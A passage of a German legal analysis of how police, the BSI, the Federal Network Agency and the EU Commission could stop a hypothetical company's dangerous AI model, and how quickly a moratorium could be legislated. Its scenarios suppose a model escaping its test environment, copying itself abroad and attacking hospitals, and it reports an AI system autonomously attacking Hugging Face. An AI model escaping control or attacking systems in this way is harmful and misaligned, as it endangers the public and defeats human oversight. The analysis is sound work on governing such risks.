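The law also lets the BSI order additional kinds of internet companies to block or redirect traffic to a named address if there is a considerable danger to protected systems such as the Federation's networks. This could cut customers off from the example company's service, but the model would keep running. The law also lets the BSI demand technical information about malicious activity and current threats from providers of digital services, which could help it find out what the model had been doing.

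#### Servers abroad and the limits of the law

According to heise's *Draft Law*, the ministry's draft of March 2026 would allow federal police officers to disable servers in other countries. This would matter if a model had copied itself abroad. But the other country might regard the operation as violating its sovereignty, and the BKA would have to find every copy.

The law has several critics. The detectives' union BDK (2025) supported Dobrindt's plans but warned that federal cyber defence would remain piecemeal without an amendment to the Basic Law. The police union GdP (2026) expected disputes over whether the Federal Police, the BKA or a Land should handle an attack, because attacks often have no identifiable place of origin. Grünewald (2026), in *Grenzen setzen in der Entgrenzung*, sees the Basic Law's separation of internal from external security as a structural obstacle and proposes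 that the BKA should provisionally take charge first. Her proposal would suit an attack by an AI system particularly well, since investigators might need days to find out where the system was running and whether a foreign state was behind the attack.

The industry association Bitkom (2026) accepts that the state needs to be more capable, but warns that deep intrusions into IT systems can create new security risks and burden uninvolved firms. The Bundesrat had similar doubts in July and asked the government to examine whether the total burden on companies was appropriate (Bundesregierung, 2026). The owner of the Frankfurt data centre would be a typical example of an uninvolved firm that could be burdened, since other customers' machines may share a network connection with the example company's.

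The bill would change little for the training run that has harmed nobody. It requires a danger in the individual case, as section 11 of the Hessian act does, and the danger must be that of a computer crime. One of the seven offences covers making programs for the purpose of such crimes, but the Constitutional Court held in 2009 that a program's mere suitability for crime is not enough. A general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking would therefore not qualify. If tests during the run showed the model breaking out of its environment, the BKA could act, provided one of the three federal situations also existed.

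### Banning an unreliable business

Section 35 of the Trade Regulation Act (Gewerbeordnung) offers a slower route. The responsible authority must prohibit a business, wholly or in part, if facts show that the person running it is unreliable and the ban is necessary to protect the public or its employees. Officials mostly use the provision against people who do not pay their taxes or who commit crimes in their business.

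The section concerns the managers' conduct, not their technology. It could not be used against conscientious managers for training a frightening model. If managers had concealed break-ins, ignored police orders and lied to the BSI, however, the authority could stop the company's training as well as its sales. It would have to collect evidence first and, if the ban was urgent, order immediate enforcement. The authority can extend the ban to the managers personally, but the parent company could appoint new ones and apply to reopen, normally after a year.

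## The EU AI Act and Germany's AI enforcement law of July 2026

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals specifically with companies like the example company, so officials applying it would not have to stretch a general rule about danger. As an EU regulation, it binds companies directly. Germany only had to decide who would enforce it, and did so in the KI-MIG, almost a year after the EU's deadline. The Bundesgesetzblatt published the KI-MIG as the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) on 28 July 2026, and it took effect the next day.

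The KI-MIG is the only German statute written for AI supervision, but it gives German officials hardly any power over the example company, because the EU has given the European Commission exclusive power to supervise the company's model and the service it sells.

### Systems and models

The AI Act distinguishes general-purpose AI models from AI systems. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, and developers can build it into many products. A system is something people use, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. The example company makes both, because the weights it trains in Hesse are a general-purpose model and the online service it sells is a system based on that model.

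The act classifies AI systems by their intended purpose. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or control a power grid. A chatbot for general use is usually not high-risk, however capable it is.

Capability matters more in the rules for models. The act presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its provider must then assess and reduce that risk. The preamble mentions help with weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control, so the EU was considering dangers like those feared from the example company.

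Section 1 of the KI-MIG covers only AI systems. Under Article 88 of the AI Act, the Commission alone enforces the duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models.

### Many authorities and few specialists

Section 2 makes the Federal Network Agency responsible for all systems that the act does not assign to another authority, but there are many exceptions. Authorities that already check products such as medical devices also check the AI in them. BaFin, the federal financial regulator, supervises AI that banks and insurers use in their regulated business. The Länder supervise their own public bodies. An independent chamber, made up of the Federal Network Agency's president and vice-presidents, deals with sensitive uses such as policing, migration and elections.

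The Bundesrat objected to this arrangement in an opinion of 27 March 2026. It complained that the bill encouraged duplicate structures, and it wanted the Federal Network Agency to supervise AI in products as well. It also asked the government to consider having the agency enforce all the AI Act's prohibitions, because the Länder would otherwise have to build additional expertise. It doubted whether the chamber complied with EU law, which requires data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies to supervise the most sensitive uses.

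Parliament kept the division of responsibilities and the chamber. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) added a first review of the structure within 18 months and the option of a joint committee of federal and Land authorities. None of the amendments added a power to stop a developer. In committee, the Christian and Social Democrats supported the amended bill, the AfD and the Greens voted against it, and Die Linke abstained.

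The Bundesrat's complaint about scattered expertise is serious because even the main authority is small. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundestag, 2026), estimated that the Federal Network Agency would need about 33 posts for specialist AI work and about ten more for administration. These officials also have to advise companies, handle complaints and run a test environment for new products. They can call in outside experts, but they would find it difficult to judge within days whether one of the world's most capable models was dangerous.

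### From a request for documents to a recall

Section 11 creates few powers of its own and refers instead to the AI Act and to Articles 14 and 16 of the EU's 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation, which officials also use against unsafe toys and electrical appliances. To see how these powers work, suppose a company in Munich buys access to the example company's model, builds an agent that controls pumps and valves, and sells it to waterworks.

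The Federal Network Agency can demand technical documents and data from the Munich firm. It can inspect the firm without notice and enter its offices during business hours, or at other times to prevent an urgent danger to public security and order. It can buy access to the agent under a false identity and reverse-engineer it. The KI-MIG also lets officials test a system remotely through a programming interface and bring in outside technicians.

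German law contains a power to switch off an AI system. If the agency finds a fault, it can require the firm to correct it. If the firm does not, the agency can restrict or prohibit sales, or order a withdrawal or a recall. A withdrawal stops the system from reaching more customers. A recall applies to systems that customers already have, and the AI Act defines it to include disabling them. The Market Surveillance Regulation also allows an order to destroy a product or make it inoperable.

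Article 79 of the AI Act determines how the agency has to proceed:

1. If it has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it examines whether the system complies with the act.
2. If the system does not comply, the agency sets a deadline of at most 15 working days for the firm to correct, withdraw or recall it.
3. If the firm does too little, the agency takes provisional measures for the German market and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
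4. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other states have to take similar steps.

The agency could set a deadline of one day. Normally it must give the firm at least ten working days to comment before it issues an order, but it can skip this step if health or safety makes the matter urgent.

### Rules that do not apply yet

Under Article 79, the agency can act only if the Munich firm has broken a rule, and few rules currently apply to it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July that amended the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready.

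| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | National powers over systems and the Commission's powers over models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that produce sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and critical infrastructure |
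| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

Even after December 2027, a system already on the market will remain exempt until its provider significantly changes the design, unless the system is meant for use by public authorities.

Article 82 is the closest the AI Act comes to a general clause. If a high-risk system complies with every rule but still endangers people or another public interest, the agency can require the provider to remove the danger. This power would be valuable against a new technology whose risks the drafters did not foresee. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the article that defines them, so a court would probably conclude that the agency cannot use Article 82 before December 2027.

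The agency could instead try to rely on Article 16 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which also covers products that break no rule but could harm the health or safety of their users. The Munich firm would answer that Articles 79 and 82 are more specific. It could add that the waterworks is the user, while the people at risk are those who drink the water.

### A lawsuit can suspend the agency's orders

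Under Section 11(7), objections and lawsuits do not suspend orders by BaFin, or orders by product authorities about AI in radio equipment and medical devices. The section does not cover orders that the Federal Network Agency issues as the general supervisor of AI. A bank would therefore have to obey an order about its credit-scoring program immediately, while the Munich firm could suspend an order about the pumps by filing an objection.

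The agency can prevent this by ordering immediate enforcement, and it may have a duty to do so. In 1990 the EU's Court of Justice held that Germany had failed to give effect to EU law on surplus table wine. Winemakers had objected to orders to have their wine distilled, which suspended the orders, and the German authorities had not ordered immediate enforcement. The case for immediate enforcement would be stronger for a dangerous AI system, but an official could still forget to order it.

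### Why the example company answers to the Commission

The agency cannot use any of these powers against the example company's own service. Under the earlier version of *Article 75*, the AI Office could supervise a system if one provider had developed both the system and its underlying model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75* explains that the AI Office is part of the Commission and that the AI Act treats the two as the same.

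The Digital Omnibus made this competence exclusive and extended it to providers that belong to the same undertaking, so it applies whether the German company or its foreign parent counts as the provider. The new rule took effect on 27 July 2026, two days before the KI-MIG, so German officials never had that act's powers over companies like this one.

The European Parliament and Council justified the change on grounds of coherence, since the Commission already supervised the models. This is sensible in ordinary times, because a service available throughout the EU should not face 27 different decisions and the Commission can hire specialists more easily than each member state can. The disadvantage is that the authority closest to the data centre cannot act.

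Exceptions apply to AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and to some systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide. If the example company itself sold an agent for waterworks, the Federal Network Agency would supervise that agent. The agency also remains responsible for firms that build their own systems on the company's model, such as the one in Munich, and for most customers. It could thus remove many dangerous products one by one, but the model behind them would stay available.

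If the agency suspects that the company's own service breaks the AI Act, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request to investigate. The request must go through Germany's single point of contact, which under the KI-MIG is the agency itself. The AI Office must reply without undue delay and within four months, by which time the company could have trained and released another model. The reply only has to state whether the AI Office intends to act.

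### What the Commission may order

**The online service.** The AI Office has the same basic powers over the service that the German agency has over the Munich firm, including withdrawal and recall. Its inspectors may enter the company's premises, copy records and question staff. They may seal the premises for as long as an inspection requires, but this does not allow them to switch off the servers inside. If the company resists, German authorities must help and can call in the police. Where German law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check whether the use of force is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary.

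The Commission can also impose a penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day the company ignores an order. This is a much stronger threat than the €500,000 fine for ignoring a ban from the Federal Criminal Police Office.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk if its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concerns.

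*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes how such an evaluation works. The European Commission can demand as much access to the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model as the company's own employees have. It can also have the company turn off logging, so that the company cannot watch how the evaluators test the model. No German authority has equally detailed rules for examining a model's internals.

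The same regulation also gives the Commission an emergency power. Under Article 5(3), it may order interim measures, expressly including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the company has broken the act, meaning that a breach seems likely at first sight, and it does not have to open formal proceedings first. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

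The company could challenge the legal basis of this power. The Commission issued the implementing regulation to set out detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. Such a regulation may not add essential powers that the EU's legislators left out, and the AI Act does not mention interim measures against model providers. A similar argument in German law would be that a ministry had exceeded its authority to issue an ordinance.

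The Commission would have a good reply, because Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model. In 1980 the Court of Justice also accepted that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation then in force did not mention them. The judges reasoned that the final decision might otherwise come too late to be useful. That reasoning would apply well to an irreversible release of model weights.

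A lawsuit in the EU courts does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, as it would under the German rule. A judge has to order the suspension. But the Commission has no police force and relies mainly on fines to make companies comply. A company that was prepared to pay the fines, or that expected to go bankrupt anyway, could keep its servers running until German officials intervened.

### Training is largely outside the act

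Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of systems and models before a provider places them on the market or puts them into service. The Act still covers testing in real-world conditions. A separate exclusion applies to systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. If the example company is training a new model that nobody outside the company can use yet, the Act appears not to apply to the training run.

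Other parts of the act, however, suggest that it also applies while a model is being developed. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and it can usually calculate this before training ends. Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also treat the main training run as part of the model's life cycle.

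These provisions fit together best if the duties about development become enforceable once the model reaches the market. The company would then have to show that it had managed the risks during training. On this reading, the Commission could punish careless training afterwards but could not interrupt it. The Commission might take a wider view of its powers, and it would have a better case if the company was continuing to train a model that customers already used.

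A voluntary code of practice, also from July 2025, goes further. Developers who accept its safety chapter promise to continue developing a model only if they consider the systemic risks acceptable. Because developers judge this themselves, the code would help most with a company that was willing to stop anyway.

Article 2 also excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. If the example company built a system only for the German armed forces, neither the Commission nor the Federal Network Agency could use the AI Act to restrict that system. The Act would still cover any version the company sold to the public.

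### How much room EU law leaves for German measures

The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU replace differing national rules with common ones so that goods and services can move freely. Lawyers call this full harmonisation when member states may not add stricter rules. According to the first paragraph of its preamble, the AI Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the act expressly authorises it.

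This is a serious obstacle to German rules on which models companies may sell. Article 114 lets a member state introduce a stricter rule afterwards only on the basis of new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and only to solve a problem specific to that state. The Commission then normally has six months to approve or reject the rule. A rule against uncontrollable AI models would hardly meet these conditions, since the danger is not specific to Germany and mostly doesn't concern the environment or the working environment.

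Lawyers could disagree about whether Germany may regulate training. One argument is that Article 2 excludes training from the act, so the EU has not harmonised it and Germany remains free to regulate it. The opposing argument is that the EU deliberately left development unregulated to encourage research, and that the preamble mentions development for this reason. The first argument seems stronger, because a preamble is not binding and cannot extend an act to matters that its articles exclude. The preamble also refers to AI systems, not models. However, a German rule on training would have to respect the EU's internal market freedoms, which allow proportionate restrictions for public security.

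Harmonisation has less effect on an order that requires one company to avert a specific danger. If the Hessian police disconnect machines that are attacking a hospital, they are enforcing the general prohibition on harming others, and they would do the same to a human hacker's computer. The Commission's exclusive competence under Article 75 covers only duties under the AI Act, so it does not prevent the police from acting.

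The police would have a weaker legal case for keeping the whole service offline for months because tests showed that the model was too capable. They would in effect be deciding whether the product may stay on the market, which is the Commission's task. The company could raise the same objection to a long ban by a health office or the economics ministry. A court would probably accept a shutdown or ban for the days or weeks the Commission needed to respond, but not as a substitute for the Commission's decision.

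National security offers Germany a wider exception, because the EU treaties leave it to the member states and the AI Act does not affect their competences over it. A government could rely on this exception if a hostile state were about to obtain the example company's weights. But in 2020 the Court of Justice held, in cases about telephone and internet data, that a state does not escape EU law merely by invoking national security. Judges would want the government to explain why the model threatened the functioning of the state and not only the safety of its users.

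The treaties also let member states take measures that disrupt the internal market during war or serious internal disturbances, after consulting each other. EU law would therefore be unlikely to prevent the government from acting after an AI agent had caused a two-week blackout.

### Three timelines for the example company

#### The training run

Suppose two of the company's researchers think the current training run is dangerous and contact the Federal Network Agency. The KI-MIG extended Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act to breaches of the AI Act, so the company may not retaliate if the researchers have good reason to believe that it has broken the AI Act. Their protection is less certain if they report only a fear that the run is dangerous.

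The agency could pass the warning to the European Commission the same day. The Commission could then check whether the company had notified it of the model, and fine the company if it had not. It could also ask for documents and access to the unfinished model. The company might refuse, citing Article 2, and the dispute could outlast the training. The Commission has no clear power to order the company to stop in the meantime. If the researchers' evidence pointed to an immediate danger, the agency would do better to call the Frankfurt police.

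#### The release

Suppose the model is finished and the company intends to publish the weights on Friday. The Commission's interim measures suit this situation best. If the Commission already had test results and evidence that the company had not properly assessed the risks, it could issue a decision before Friday. Without either, it would probably need weeks, because evaluators would first have to get access to the model and test it.

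The company would argue that it cannot have broken the rules for models on the market before putting its model there. The Commission could answer that a power to keep a model off the market would lose much of its value if the Commission could use it only after release. It could also point to a duty that applies before release, such as notification. No court has decided this, but the Commission's reading fits the text better.

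The parent company might still publish the weights from abroad. The AI Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market even if based outside the EU, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. The Commission could fine the parent, but it could not retrieve copies people had downloaded.

#### The running service

Finally, suppose customers have used the service to hack several German hospitals. The Federal Network Agency cannot order the company to shut the service down, but it can ask the AI Office to investigate the service and the Commission to examine the model. In an emergency the AI Office would presumably answer within days, and the Commission could order interim measures against the model without waiting for that answer.

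The order would require a breach of the AI Act, such as a failure to reduce a known systemic risk. Repeated break-ins would be good evidence of a breach, though the company could argue that even careful safeguards sometimes fail. If the Commission concluded that there was a breach, it could have the model withdrawn throughout the EU, which no German authority can do.

The agency could act faster against a German firm that had built its own hacking agent on the model, but until December 2027 it would struggle to find a rule in the AI Act that the firm had broken. The Hessian police would not need to identify a breach of the Act before disconnecting the example company's servers from the hospitals the servers were attacking.

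## Passing a new law in days: 1977, 2008 and a possible AI moratorium

No existing power clearly lets German officials stop the example company's training run before anything has happened. This would matter less if parliament could grant that power by law within a week. It passed laws that quickly in 1977, against imprisoned terrorists, and in 2008, to rescue the banks.

An ordinary bill takes months. If it comes from the government, it goes first to the Bundesrat, which normally has six weeks to comment. The Bundestag then debates it in three readings, with committee work after the first and short waiting periods set by its own rules. The Bundesrat votes, the federal president signs, and the act appears in the Federal Law Gazette. The Basic Law fixes the order of these steps but sets hardly any minimum periods, so a determined majority can complete them in days.

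### Two timetables

On 5 September 1977 the Red Army Faction (RAF), a left-wing terrorist group, kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, the president of the employers' association, and killed his driver and three police officers. The kidnappers demanded the release of eleven prisoners. The government suspected that RAF prisoners were helping to direct the group through their lawyers. The Contact Ban Act allowed it to cut such prisoners off from all contact, even with their lawyers.

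The Financial Market Stabilisation Act of 2008 followed the collapse of the American bank Lehman Brothers. It created a fund that could guarantee up to €400 billion of bank debt and spend up to €80 billion more, mainly to supply banks with capital.

| Step | Contact Ban Act | Financial Market Stabilisation Act |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis begins | Monday 5 September 1977 | Monday 15 September 2008 |
| Bill introduced | Wednesday 28 September | Tuesday 14 October |
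| First reading | Wednesday 28 September | Wednesday 15 October |
| Final vote in the Bundestag | Thursday 29 September | Friday 17 October |
| Vote in the Bundesrat | Friday 30 September | Friday 17 October |
| Act takes effect | Sunday 2 October | Saturday 18 October |

Both bills formally came from parliamentary groups in the Bundestag, which avoided the six weeks the Bundesrat normally gets to comment on government bills first. Committees had a day or two to review each bill instead of months. The 1977 act passed by 371 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, and the 2008 act by 476 to 99.

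The government used the same device for the pandemic restrictions of April 2021, popularly known as the federal emergency brake. Volkmann (2022), in *Von der Logik der Form zur Logik der Tat*, describes how the chancellor and vice-chancellor agreed on the content, ministry officials wrote the text, and the government passed it to the coalition groups as a "drafting aid". Commentators have long debated whether this circumvents Article 76(2), without settling it. The legal experts invited to the hearing had two or three days to read the bill, which Volkmann thought raised constitutional doubts throughout.

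Parliament needed less than a week in both cases, but it had no bill to debate until more than three weeks had passed in 1977, and four in 2008. Ministers first had to decide that they needed a statute, and then what it should say. In 2008 the law firm Freshfields, whose clients included banks, helped the finance ministry with the drafting. An AI bill would probably need outside help too, and many of the people who understand large training runs work for companies that carry them out.

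The 2008 act was also easier to pass because it offered money to banks that applied for it. A bill allowing the government to expropriate the shareholders of a failing bank, Hypo Real Estate, took about six weeks, from cabinet approval on 18 February 2009 to the Bundesrat vote on 3 April. Like that bill, a moratorium would be coercive, so six weeks may be a better guide than five days unless the danger is obvious to everyone.

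### What the courts have said about hurried laws

The Constitutional Court upheld the Contact Ban Act on 1 August 1978. It regarded the security of the population as a constitutional value and accepted that the state could restrict even access to a lawyer to save lives. The act's safeguards helped it survive review. It applied to any terrorist group and did not mention the RAF. A minister had to formally find a present danger to life, limb or liberty, and a court had to confirm the finding within two weeks. The finding lapsed after 30 days unless the minister made a new one.

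The act is still in force, but nobody has used it since 1977. Parliament could write an AI statute on the same pattern. The power to stop a training run would take effect only once a minister found a specific danger, and a judge would review that finding soon afterwards. Drafting the statute before a crisis would also avoid the weeks that ministers lost in 1977 and 2008.

No court has overturned the 2008 act because of its speed, but the Constitutional Court has since become more protective of members of parliament. In February 2012 it ruled that the Bundestag could not leave most urgent decisions about the euro rescue fund to a panel of nine members. On 5 July 2023 it went further and forbade the Bundestag to hold that week's final readings of a bill on replacing heating systems. Thomas Heilmann, a Christian Democrat member, had complained that he had too little time to study the bill.

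This was an interim order based on weighing the consequences, and the heating law was not due to take effect until the following January. The balance would be very different if an AI model might escape within days. But a coalition that rushed through an AI law because the summer recess was approaching might well lose in court.

The opposition could cause some delay without going to court. Under the Bundestag's rules, two thirds of the members present must normally agree to drop the waiting period before the second reading. The AfD and Die Linke could together block this and delay the bill by a few days. The Bundesrat could delay it longer by sending it to the committee that mediates between the two chambers.

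### The days before a law takes effect

The RAF prisoners were locked in their cells while parliament debated the 1977 law, and the banks did not want to avoid the 2008 law. The example company, however, could read about a moratorium bill on Monday and send its half-trained model to its parent company by that evening. Even a law passed in five days might therefore come too late, unless officials had already stopped the transfer under the foreign trade law or persuaded a court to accept a short pause under police law.

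Courts have sometimes tolerated such a gap. In October 2020, Bavaria's highest administrative court doubted that the old infection clause still supported closing restaurants, but it left the closures in place because it expected parliament to create a proper basis soon. Volkmann considers this legally untenable, because a restriction is unlawful if the state has no statutory basis on the day it restricts the right, and nobody can know whether a bill will pass or in what form. He is right about the principle, but a government lawyer would cite the decision to defend a one-week pause while the Bundestag was debating a moratorium.

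### Acting first and citing necessity

In 1977 the authorities acted before the statute was passed. From 6 September, the Länder isolated dozens of prisoners at the request of the federal justice minister, Hans-Jochen Vogel. The Code of Criminal Procedure guaranteed the prisoners contact with their defence lawyers, and some judges ordered prisons to let the lawyers in. The ministries relied on section 34 of the Criminal Code to justify the isolation.

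Section 34 covers justifying necessity. A person who commits an offence does not act unlawfully if the offence is the only way to avert a present danger to life, property or another legal interest, the interest protected substantially outweighs the one harmed, and the act is an appropriate means. A typical example is a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a snowstorm.

The Federal Court of Justice was the most important defender of section 34 as a basis for state action. It approved the isolation on 23 September 1977, treating the section as an expression of a general legal principle that the state could also invoke. Some criminal lawyers agreed, arguing that it would be strange if a private citizen could do more to save a life than a minister. Because of the act that followed, the Constitutional Court did not have to settle the question.

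The government had used the same argument earlier in a case involving a dangerous technology. Klaus Traube was a manager at Interatom, the company building the fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The domestic intelligence service suspected him of contacts with terrorists and feared he might help them obtain nuclear material. In January 1976 its officers broke into his house and planted a microphone. After Der Spiegel exposed the operation in 1977, interior minister Werner Maihofer cited section 34 to justify it. The suspicion turned out to be unfounded.

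The lawyer Knut Amelung argued in 1977 that a rule about when a person escapes punishment cannot enlarge the powers of the state. Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, later a judge of the Constitutional Court, warned a year later that section 34 would become an open-ended authorisation for any authority. Statutes specify who may act, under what conditions and with what controls, but section 34 specifies none of this. If it were enough to authorise state action, the detailed limits in every police act would be pointless, because officials could exceed them whenever they judged the danger great enough. Volkmann, drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, adds that a state under the rule of law may not conclude that it has the legal means to act just because its aim is good.

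Most constitutional lawyers share these objections, which seem to rule out using section 34 to close a data centre, even if the section protected the officer responsible from punishment.

Böckenförde wanted the constitution to grant and regulate emergency powers openly, and to keep temporary measures separate from ordinary law so that they could not gradually become part of it. Germany has never adopted such a clause, so in an unforeseen emergency officials must either wait for parliament or use an argument that most experts reject.

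### If the Bundestag cannot meet

Passing a law quickly requires a working parliament. Germany might not have one if an AI agent had cut off electricity and communications in much of the country and most members could not reach Berlin.

Article 81, the "legislative emergency", is meant for a different situation, in which the chancellor has lost a confidence vote and the Bundestag can meet but refuses to pass an urgent bill. The federal president can then declare the emergency with the Bundesrat's consent. The Bundestag gets another vote, for which it may take up to four weeks, but the bill can become law without its approval. No government has used the article.

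In the Parliamentary Council, which wrote the 1949 Basic Law, the Social Democrat Walter Menzel proposed letting the government issue emergency decrees when force majeure kept a chamber of parliament from working, provided the presidents of both chambers agreed. The Council eventually deleted the article, apparently because members had come to think it too narrow and complicated to be useful. The Joint Committee, created in 1968, can stand in for parliament only in a state of defence.

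In spring 2020 Wolfgang Schäuble, then president of the Bundestag, proposed an emergency parliament that could also work in a pandemic. Most politicians and constitutional lawyers who commented opposed it, partly because they feared a small committee would be too convenient. Schäuble still said in summer 2021 that the existing rules were inadequate.

The Bundestag is presumed to have a quorum until somebody challenges it, so a few dozen members could pass a statute if every parliamentary group cooperated. During the first Covid lockdown, the groups in the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia agreed not to raise such a challenge. An agreement like this would fail if a single group broke it and challenged the quorum.

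Several Länder are better prepared:

- In Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia, the government can issue emergency ordinances with the force of law if parliament cannot meet, but a parliamentary committee has to take part.
- In Rhineland-Palatinate, the government can issue them alone and must submit them to parliament immediately.
- Baden-Württemberg, Saxony and, since 2021, Schleswig-Holstein provide for a small emergency parliament instead.

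No Land has needed these rules since 1949. Hesse's rule could matter for the example company because the Länder make police law. If the blackout kept the parliament in Wiesbaden from meeting, the Hessian government could by ordinance give its police a new power to close data centres while the Federation was still unable to legislate. The ordinance would have to respect basic rights and federal law, and the government could not issue it merely because parliament was divided.

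### Writing a moratorium

A bill could impose a six-month moratorium that forbids anyone in Germany to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, and could authorise the Federal Network Agency to stop violations.

#### Federal power and single cases

The Federation would rely on its power to legislate on economic matters under Article 74. For this subject, Article 72(2) also requires a federal law to be necessary, for instance to preserve legal or economic unity. That should be easy to show, since a company banned in Hesse could otherwise rent servers in Bavaria. Training runs at universities are harder to classify as economic matters. Parliament removed similar doubts about genetic engineering in 1994 by adding the subject to the Basic Law, but has never done so for AI. Article 87(3) lets the Federation assign enforcement to a federal agency without the Bundesrat's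 consent.

Article 19(1) forbids laws that restrict basic rights in a single case only, so parliament could not pass an act that named the example company and left its competitors alone. But it may respond to a single case if the law is worded generally enough to cover others. Volkmann explains that the Constitutional Court has never objected in principle to statutes tailored to one situation. The nuclear phase-out gave each reactor its own closing date, and the court accepted this because the law covered all the reactors still licensed to produce power. A computing threshold that only one German company currently exceeds would probably be allowed too, if parliament based the number on the danger and applied it to anyone who reached it later.

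The ban should take effect through agency orders, so that the company could challenge them in court. Volkmann calls the 2021 emergency brake, which needed no such orders, a police order in the form of a statute. People could at most ask an administrative court whether the restrictions applied to them, not whether the restrictions were proportionate. A judge reviewing an order could also correct a factual mistake, such as how much computing power a run had used.

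#### Proportionality and research

The case law on reactors and the pandemic would give parliament considerable freedom to act on a risk that experts dispute. The main problem would be explaining what the six-month pause is for. If the government used it to test existing models and set up inspections, a court could see how the pause served its purpose. The company would have a decent argument that it was bearing a heavy burden for little benefit if the government merely hoped that other countries would follow. Judges would also expect parliament to explain why a milder rule would not be enough, such as permitting training as long as outside evaluators can examine the model at fixed intervals and stop the run.

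Freedom of research requires more care, but Germany has banned some kinds of research before. The Embryo Protection Act of 1990 makes it a crime to create embryos for research, and the Stem Cell Act of 2002 prohibits importing embryonic stem cells but allows exceptions for important projects. An AI moratorium could follow the Stem Cell Act and let an independent board approve safety research above the threshold. The moratorium would not cover smaller experiments.

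A German court once imposed something like a moratorium itself. Hoechst, a chemical company, wanted to produce insulin with genetically modified bacteria in Frankfurt, and neighbours objected to its licence. On 6 November 1989 the Hessian Higher Administrative Court, which later decided the Biblis case, stopped the project. It held that nobody could operate such a plant until parliament had expressly permitted the technology, because the state had to protect life and health. Parliament then passed a Genetic Engineering Act, which took effect in July 1990.

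Most lawyers thought the decision was wrong because it reversed the statutory basis requirement, which limits the state. A company does not need a statute to do what no law forbids. Opponents of the example company could cite the case, but they would have no licence to challenge, and the later CERN decision suggests that judges would now expect them to show much more than the absence of a statute.

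#### EU law

The AI Act leaves member states little room to ban the sale of models, but it excludes research and development, so they probably have more room to pause training. The bill should therefore cover training and leave releases to the Commission.

A second EU rule, Directive 2015/1535, requires member states to notify the Commission of draft technical rules for products and online services, and then normally to wait three months before adopting them. If a state fails to notify the Commission, courts must refuse to apply the rule against companies. In 2019, the Court of Justice held that a German law of 2013, which gave press publishers rights against search engines such as Google, was unenforceable because the government had never notified the Commission of it.

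Whether the directive covers a rule on training is debatable. Training is not a service that customers order, but a ban on making a product can count as a technical rule, and a court might regard model weights as a product. The safe course for the government is to notify the rule and invoke the exception for urgent cases, which removes the waiting period. This exception covers serious and unforeseeable circumstances involving public health or safety. The company would object that the danger was foreseeable, since the government had debated it throughout the autumn of 2026.

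### The German debate since September 2026

The idea of a moratorium reached German politics through the AI companies. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most powerful models, independent evaluators inside the companies and international rules. One reason he gave was that an AI system had autonomously attacked the platform Hugging Face some weeks earlier.

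On 14 September, Konstantin von Notz, deputy leader of the Green group in the Bundestag, and his office manager Jörn Pohl responded in a guest article for the news site T-Online. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Von Notz fordert Moratorium für neue KI-Anwendungen*, they wrote that time was so short that a moratorium on new AI applications could hardly be avoided any longer. They argued that humanity's survival must not depend on the goodwill of a few technology oligarchs. They also wanted closer monitoring of AI laboratories and international minimum rules, with the UN coordinating because no other body seemed able to.

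A German moratorium on new *applications* would conflict with the AI Act, because the EU has harmonised the rules for applications. It would also leave the example company free to keep training. Von Notz and Pohl were mainly appealing for international action, so it may be unfair to read their phrase as a draft statute, but a statute based on it would have to ban something other than new applications.

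The government rejected a halt the same day. 凤凰网's *德国数字部* (2026), a Chinese report of a Reuters story, quotes a spokesperson for the digital ministry as saying that stopping development was not a viable option for Europe, because digital sovereignty required more AI development and innovation. But the ministry took the companies' warnings seriously and described systems that break out of test environments and enter other systems on their own as a completely new threat that called for new policies. The spokesperson said that effective rules would need the United States and China, and that Germany was raising the subject in the G7.

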